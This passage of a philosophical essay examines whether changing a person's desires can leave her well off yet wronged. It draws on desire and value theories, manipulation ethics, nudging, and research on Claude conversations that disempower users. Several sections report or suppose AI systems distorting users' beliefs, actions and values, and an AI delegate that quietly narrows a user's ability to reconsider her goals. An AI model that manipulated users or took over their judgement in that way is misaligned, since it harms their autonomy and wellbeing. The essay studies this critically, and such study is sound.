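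The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem that people like having their judgement replaced until they find out how it harms them. The researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of distorted judgements and actions, so it isn't surprising that these conversations got poor ratings. People also rate whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a version in which Claude asked what they thought. Users who rate conversations may not be typical either.

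The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts human approval during training. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude produce up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies gives the model's preferences more influence over the result. If it strongly favoured disempowering answers, their share should have risen with the number of replies, but it hardly changed. This preference model therefore neither encouraged nor discouraged Claude from taking over people's judgement. The test covered only single replies, so it can't rule out the slower kind of influence that worked on Bob.

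Deciding which replies were disempowering was difficult. The automatic grader sometimes classed two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". A reader might take such a phrase as a reminder to think again, or might skip it as a politeness.

### After the conversation ends

Neither the frequencies nor the ratings show how these people's lives went afterwards. Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her partner is manipulative, accepts that he is, gives the conversation a thumbs up and leaves him. Her transcript and rating are the same whether, a year later, she is much happier or misses him and thinks she judged him by standards she had never held before.

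In the main sample, Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual distortion of users' beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of their actions in 0.018 per cent. They detected none in value judgements, but warn against taking this as evidence that none occurred. Their method would detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. People who lose touch with their values in a bad relationship may take years to notice, and they have little reason to go back to an old chat to report it.

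Disempowerment in their sense is also different from being badly off. They describe someone who values deep friendships, sees his situation accurately and makes every effort, but lives too far from the people he cares about. He is fully empowered, but on a value theory his life is going worse than it might. Someone else could defer to Claude about everything and, by luck, end up with work and friends she really values.

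The classifications also have limits. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's over 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which gives guidance on an analysis tool described in the 2024 paper whose method the study followed, warns that Claude's summaries of groups of conversations sometimes assume the worst and overstate safety problems. The more lurid descriptions therefore call for caution, but the frequencies are less affected because the classifier could answer "none". The tool also draws a new random sample for each study, so researchers can't use it to follow the same people over time.

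Controlled experiments could come closer to answering the question. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials on the psychological effects of sustained interaction with AI (Kirk et al., 2025; Luettgau et al., 2025) and report that neither found discernible long-term benefits to psychosocial health or wellbeing. This counts against the idea that people who keep returning to an assistant must be getting something good from it, but it doesn't show that anyone's values changed. Sharma and colleagues also cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2025) in which people who talked to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict became less willing to repair the relationship, which is closer to a change in what people want. To find out whether such a change is bad for them, researchers would need to record participants' values beforehand, compare participants with people who don't use the assistant,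 and follow up long after the novelty has worn off.

Even then, the results would need interpreting. If users ended up caring less about their old friends and reported more satisfaction, a desire theorist could call the experiment a success.

### Being able to leave and to change one's mind

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that people's satisfaction does not settle whether an AI system benefits them. This conceptual paper is about how to measure value in an economy where AI can do much of the cognitive work people are now paid for. Ruan argues that measuring value by people's choices assumes that their preferences are independent of the system serving them. If a system can make people want something more, or make the alternatives seem out of reach, then clicks and purchases are no longer independent evidence that it benefits them. The more influence it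 has, the more we need other evidence, such as whether people endorse their preferences on reflection and how they are doing by separate measures of wellbeing.

A desire theorist can accept much of this, because clicks may be a poor guide to what attracts people. Ruan also makes the more controversial claim that satisfying a preference a system induced is not equivalent to the flourishing that comes with a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. People also need worthwhile options, an understanding of the consequences, the ability to refuse or leave, and a say in how the systems that structure their choices are run.

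The ability to stop using an AI system is different from the ability to reconsider the goal it serves, and a system can weaken either one alone. Ruan describes an AI delegate that pursues the goal someone gave it while gradually narrowing their capacity to reconsider that goal. Suppose Mara asks an assistant to help her finish her book. It plans her days, declines invitations and shows her only what is relevant to the next chapter. She could switch it off at any time, but after two years she seldom meets anything that might make her wonder whether the book is worth it. In another case, she might have plenty of doubts but be unable to leave because the assistant holds all her notes and letters and she can't take them elsewhere.

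Ruan treats these abilities as a floor, so gains elsewhere can't make up for losing them. On Ruan's theory, a system that made Mara unable to reconsider her wants would not be worth having however much it raised her score, whereas on the simple desire theory a large enough increase would justify it.

Some people will object that they don't want all their commitments to be open to revision. A nun who takes permanent vows may value them partly because they are permanent. Ruan could reply that the nun can still think about her vows and come to see them differently, even if she has promised not to leave. But if she would rather lose that ability too, Ruan's theory implies that keeping it is still better for her. A strict subjectivist can't agree, but a value theorist can defend the ability more easily, since Raibley's model agent revises values that bring only misery.

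That defence also suggests a way to test whether someone can really revise a value. Suppose a manager has given Mara a love of the violin and left her free to stop. If playing began to hurt her hands or bore her, we could see whether her love of it weakened. If it would survive any amount of pain and boredom, she can't really revise it, even if she can easily put the violin down.

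## Can a managed person be well off and still be wronged?

Someone who breaks into a neighbour's flat to mend a burst pipe may leave her better off and still owe her an apology. Desire and value theorists can say much the same about the manager. Perhaps Mara is well off with her evenings by the river, as her score of 16 implies, and people object because the manager had no right to change her. On this reply, the manager wrongs Mara by violating her autonomy, her authority to run her life by her own judgement, but this need not make her life go worse for her.

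The reply lets theorists keep a simple account of wellbeing and still condemn the manager. L.W. Sumner can't use it, because he makes autonomy a condition of wellbeing, but most other subjectivists could.

### What the manager does wrong

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. In one of the entry's examples, Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He may have been right to do it, but helping her honestly would have been better.

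It is harder to say what makes manipulation wrong. The usual explanation is that it undermines autonomy. But Irving is helping Tonya keep to a decision she made for herself, so at most he undermines her autonomy briefly to protect it for longer. Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy has much to do with it. She argues that manipulators usually leave people to make their own choices, and that a rational person would welcome some manipulation, since courtship often involves so much of it. Her argument applies to a manager that sends Mara true stories about friendships that ended badly, because Mara still decides what to make of them, but it hardly applies to a manager that uses surgery.

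Massimo Renzo thinks a manipulator uses another person's capacity to act for reasons as a means to the manipulator's own ends, even when the motives are kind. He writes of manipulating someone for their own happiness, "I am still imposing my end on you." The manager with the stories fits this description very well, because each story gives Mara a reason to be wary of her friend, and the manager relies on her to respond to it sensibly.

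Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is not wrong in itself, and that when it is wrong, this is because it infringes some other right. In her abstract, reproduced by Soziopolis, she specifies that she means rights against interference, not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. Surgery without permission plainly infringes such a right. But it is unclear what right the manager infringes by posting true stories, or by persuading Mara's landlord to pave the ground behind her house. If there is none, Gibert has to say that these methods don't wrong Mara. A desire theorist who already counts Mara as well off would then have no objection to them on her behalf.

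Other accounts of manipulation are awkward for subjectivists. Robert Noggle holds that manipulators induce mistakes, which can include inappropriate desires and emotions as well as false beliefs. If Mara's love of the river is a mistake of this kind, her desires have to meet a standard that the desires themselves don't set, as in Forrester's theory of fitting desires. Anne Barnhill defines manipulation partly as influencing people in ways that are typically not in their self-interest, or probably not in the circumstances. To apply her definition to Mara, we would first need to know what is in Mara's interest.

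The reply also has to show that the wrong is serious enough to make the manager's conduct unjustified. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong all things considered. An interrogator who tricks a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden seems justified by the lives he saves. If Mara really gains, a large enough gain might justify the manager too. A defender of the reply can answer that benefiting someone doesn't excuse wronging her unless she agrees to it. Many people accept this about surgery on competent adults who refuse it. If wronging her is the whole objection to the manager, though, the objection should disappear when Mara's wants change without anyone wronging her.

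### If nobody did it

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined an accident or stroke that leaves an intelligent adult in the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies the man's few remaining desires. Most people think something terrible has happened to him, although nobody has wronged him. Fischer (2009), in *Our Stories*, uses the case to argue that something can harm a person who has no unpleasant experiences as a result and can no longer have any.

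A desire theorist can explain this without mentioning any wrong. Suppose that before the injury the man's satisfied desires had a total strength of 60 and his frustrated ones 30, so that he scored 30. If he now wants only warmth and food, and has both, with a total strength of 5, he scores 5. His contentment doesn't make up for losing most of what made his life good.

In a cleaner test, Mara's new score stays high. Suppose there is no manager, and a fever changes her wants exactly as the manager did. She recovers fully, stops answering her friend's messages, and is delighted with the river, the bakery and the hills. She scores 16, where she would have scored 0 without the fever. Her friend will probably still say "poor Mara", and mean that something bad has happened to Mara as well as to the friendship. If so, wrongdoing can't fully explain why the managed life looks bad. It may still be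 part of the explanation, since many people will find the manager's version worse.

But not every such change looks like a misfortune. After a heart attack, a man may stop caring about promotion and want to spend his days with his grandchildren, and his family will call it a blessing. So a change isn't bad just because nobody chose it. In Mara's case, it seems to matter that she lost a friend. An objective-list theorist can easily explain this, because most such lists include friendship. A subjectivist can appeal to the reactive view, on which Mara could benefit only from the satisfaction of wants she already had. But that changes the theory of wellbeing, which the reply was meant to avoid.

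Suppose that Mara is unconscious and a doctor could stop the fever in its first hour with a tablet. If the change the fever causes would be good for her, then concern for her wellbeing is a reason to let it run. Most people would be appalled by a doctor who reasoned like that. The defender can say that the doctor should give her the tablet out of respect for what she would have wanted, whether or not it is good for her. This is consistent, and it means that the case can involve a wrong after all. But it also means that Mara's old wants limit what a doctor may do to her without affecting how well off she is afterwards. Some people will find that division natural, while others will suspect that we respect her old wants partly because losing what she cared about is bad for her.

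### If she asked for it

Being changed at one's own request is often a good thing. People try to stop smoking, drink less or like exercise, and many are glad of help. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) reports an online survey of about 200 people in which 70 per cent agreed that they had a self-control issue and 22 per cent disagreed. If one of them asks a hypnotist to remove a craving, and it works, the hypnotist hasn't wronged anybody and the client is probably better off.

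Suppose Mara, worn out by years of failing to finish her book, comes to want a quiet life for its own sake, with a strength of 20. She understands exactly what the manager can do, and asks it to replace her wants for the friendship, the book and the garden but leave her want for quiet in place. The table gives each life two scores, one based on the wants she has when she asks and one based on the wants she would have afterwards.

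| | Life if left alone | Life after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by her wants when she asks | 8 − 6 − 2 − 20 = −20 | −8 − 6 − 2 + 20 = 4 |
| Scored by her wants afterwards | −8 + 6 + 2 − 20 = −20 | 8 + 6 + 2 + 20 = 36 |

She gains on either scoring, and the manager has her permission. Anyone who still thinks the change is bad for her can't blame a lack of consent or say that she betrays what she wanted before, because on balance she wanted the change. Some people will probably be sorry that she gave up her friend, while others will compare her to a woman who retires to a village and is happier there.

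Forrester's desire machine, which makes people want everything that happens, is a harder case for the defender. People could volunteer for it with full information, and they would still end up lethargic and pleased about every injustice. Many of us would pity the volunteers as much as people who were forced in. The defender can't just reply that the volunteers had no good reason to enter, because, as Forrester accepts, having no good reason to enter is different from being no better off inside.

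A better answer is that we have some doubt about the volunteers' consent. People who ask to stop caring about everything they love are usually exhausted or depressed, and we would want a doctor to see them before anyone agreed. If their judgement is impaired, whoever grants the request may wrong them after all. The volunteers also bind their later selves, who will never want to reconsider. These are good reasons for a helper to hesitate, but if we still pity a volunteer who is calm, informed and in good health, we can't explain the pity by doubting her consent.

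### Can we trust these reactions?

The defender can also deny that such reactions are evidence. Nobody has met a person whose fever only replaced three wants with three others. Illnesses that change people's characters usually disable them too, so when we imagine the fever we may picture confusion, isolation and a friend at the bedside, whatever the story says. Experiments on the experience machine found that many participants ignored its stipulations, and that a preference for the status quo explained some of their resistance. Similar mistakes could easily affect judgements about Mara. We first meet her with her old wants, so we naturally favour them over whatever replaces them.

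We could check for this by telling the story the other way round. Suppose a woman has always loved her evenings alone by the river. Then a fever makes her want a close friend, a finished book and a garden, and she gets only the friend. If people feel sorry for her too, they may just be siding with whichever wants they heard about first. If they are glad that she now has a friend, their reaction to Mara probably depends on what friendship is worth. I know of no experiment that has tried this.

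Desire theorists who dismiss intuitions about strange cases risk losing one of their best arguments. They reject hedonism largely because the experience machine seems bad for the people in it, and that case is hypothetical too. They could reply that the machine is less strange than it looks, since people do discover that their partners deceived them, and mind very much, whereas people whose values have changed are often glad of it. But the manager also makes Mara glad, so her gladness doesn't show that the reaction against the change is mistaken.

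The defender can also borrow Heathwood's reply about the grass-counter and say that Mara's life lacks something other than wellbeing. After the fever she may lack constancy, or loyalty to a friend who did nothing to deserve being dropped. This could explain why we think less of her life, but it explains less well why we feel sorry for her.

### How to help a friend

Whether or not the reply succeeds, a helper who accepts value fulfilment theory needs to know what to do. Tiberius, who writes mostly about friends, suggests that the helper find out what the other person's core values are, how well that person is succeeding by them, and whether their present course will lead to a life rich in value fulfilment. The helper needs more than a list of values, because people understand success differently. Suppose a woman thinks her brother is a poor father because he is always at work. She needs to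 know whether being a good father means, to him, being at home in the evenings or giving his children the security he never had. If it means giving them security, he may be doing quite well by his own standards.

Since Tiberius denies that each person has a single best life, the helper doesn't need a detailed picture of one. The helper only needs to find a change that would make the person's current life better, which is often easy. Nearly everyone benefits from relief of pain, illness or poverty, and most people benefit from help with projects they already value. A friend who followed this advice would help Mara with her book and her garden without trying to change what she wants.

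Helping is difficult when a person's values themselves seem to be the problem. Both the helper and the person may be wrong about what she values, what would suit her better, and whether she could change. Tiberius recommends learning more about the individual and about how people in general change. Until then, she thinks it is safest to assume that people share the values almost everyone holds.

Even a helper who is right can do damage. Someone who keeps criticising a friend's choice of partner may find that the friend stops confiding in them, and isn't there to help when the relationship ends. For Tiberius, setting aside someone's actual values can make sense under four conditions:

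- the values are truly harmful to the person
- the person could change them
- the helper has the right relationship with the person, which depends on trust, intimacy, tact and how closely their lives are connected
- the helper is in a good position to know all this

The conditions become stricter as the help becomes more intrusive, from advice to force. Meeting only part of a condition isn't enough. Divorced partners may know each other better than anyone else, but neither can assume that the other means well. Parents may want only what is good for their adult daughter but still see her as she was at twelve.

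The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this advice perceptive but points out that the difficulties arise on any theory of wellbeing. A hedonist who wants to cheer up a friend can also misread him, or annoy him by interfering. So Tiberius is cautious mostly because ordinary helpers know too little and can easily ruin a friendship.

The manager isn't in that situation. It may know Mara's psychology completely. It can change her, so the second condition is no obstacle. It can also make her trust it and remove any resentment she would otherwise feel. The remaining condition is that her present values be truly harmful. They aren't, since an unfinished book does her no serious damage, so on a plain reading of the advice, they shouldn't be replaced. But Tiberius emphasises serious harm partly because acting under uncertainty is risky, and it makes more sense to override values that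 endanger someone than values that are just less than ideal. That reason doesn't apply to a helper that takes no risks, so the manager would need another reason to leave Mara with values that are merely less than ideal.

### What people see as good for them

A government knows much less about a person than the person's friends do. Daniel Haybron and Tiberius argue in *Well-Being Policy* (2015) that a government that sets out to promote wellbeing should promote the "personal welfare values" of the people affected, meaning the values they regard as bearing on how well their own lives go. These may be pleasure for a hedonist and excellence for an Aristotelian. A passing preference, such as one for a cheaper brand of soap, wouldn't count.

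Haybron and Tiberius call this pragmatic subjectivism. Their argument for it rests on respect for persons, not on a subjectivist theory of wellbeing. Citizens disagree about what makes a life good, and a government that acts on one contested theory, even a correct one, overrides the judgements that people who reject the theory make about their own lives. An objective-list theorist could therefore think that a town's residents would be better off with an opera house, and still agree that the council should build the sports ground that the residents regard as good for them.

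This rule fits the distinction between being wronged and being worse off, because it gives a reason not to impose a life on people even if that life would be good. It also leaves a gap, because governments influence people's values through schools, broadcasting and the design of towns. If a council spends twenty years teaching children to love opera, the residents may come to want the opera house. The rule then favours building it, but doesn't settle whether the council should have taught them to want it.

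### When the helper can change the answer

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler similarly say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard works well when people already know what they want, as when a driver enters a destination and a satellite navigation system plans the route. Sunstein calls this paternalism about means rather than ends.

Sunstein admits that the rule is much less useful when the nudge itself produces the judgement. In his example, a default rule puts Mary in a cheap Bronze health plan, which she prefers and keeps. If the default is instead an expensive Gold plan with better cover, she prefers that. Whichever plan she gets, she will agree that she is better off. Sunstein replies that the rule still excludes anything she would dislike afterwards, but he sees the danger and recalls the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where Winston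 Smith loves Big Brother. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, reports the economist Robert Sugden's response that, on such a test, any nudge that changes someone's decision counts as making them better off.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same gap in decisions that transform a person's life, since people might be happy whichever way they chose. They suggest that assessing welfare directly may settle some of these cases. This does not help a subjectivist with Mara's case, because the dispute is about how to assess her welfare after her wants have changed.

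Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, reject approval after the fact because it would license altering people's behaviour on the ground that it will be good for them. They discuss a proposal to give cafeteria customers smaller plates to correct the illusion that makes people take too much. Customers are apparently just as satisfied. But people also take plate size as a sign of how much they should eat, so a small plate may replace one bias with another, and we can't tell from the customers' satisfaction whether it has done that or corrected the illusion.

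Fabian and Dold want policymakers to rely on what they call agentic preferences, which people form by trying things and paying attention to how they feel. Someone who dreams of being an astronaut may keep skipping the gym but love her astrochemistry course. If missing the training doesn't upset her, she may realise that research on the ground would suit her better. This is a sensible account of how people find out what suits them, and it implies that a helper should give them room to experiment. But it assumes that the feelings come from the person. A manager could give Mara a little burst of joy whenever she walks by the river alone, and she would conclude from experience that solitude suits her.

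A stricter rule is to help people with the ends they had before the helper arrived. This forbids replacing Mara's wants, but it needn't forbid all influence. In another of Sunstein's examples, Jonathan, who likes talking on his phone while driving, stops after seeing some vivid warnings and is glad he did. The warnings changed what he prefers to do in the car, but presumably he always wanted to get home alive, so the rule can allow them. It can also allow the helper to grant Mara's own request for a quiet life, since she had that end before she asked.

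The rule gives no guidance when someone has no settled ends yet. Sunstein suggests looking at what informed people typically choose when nobody steers them, which a manager can't affect by working on Mara alone. Most such people would keep a close friend. But this standard could be wrong about anyone unusual, such as a hermit. It is also of limited use to the parents of a two-year-old, because they have to start raising the child before they can find out what it values, and the child may end up equally glad of several very different upbringings.
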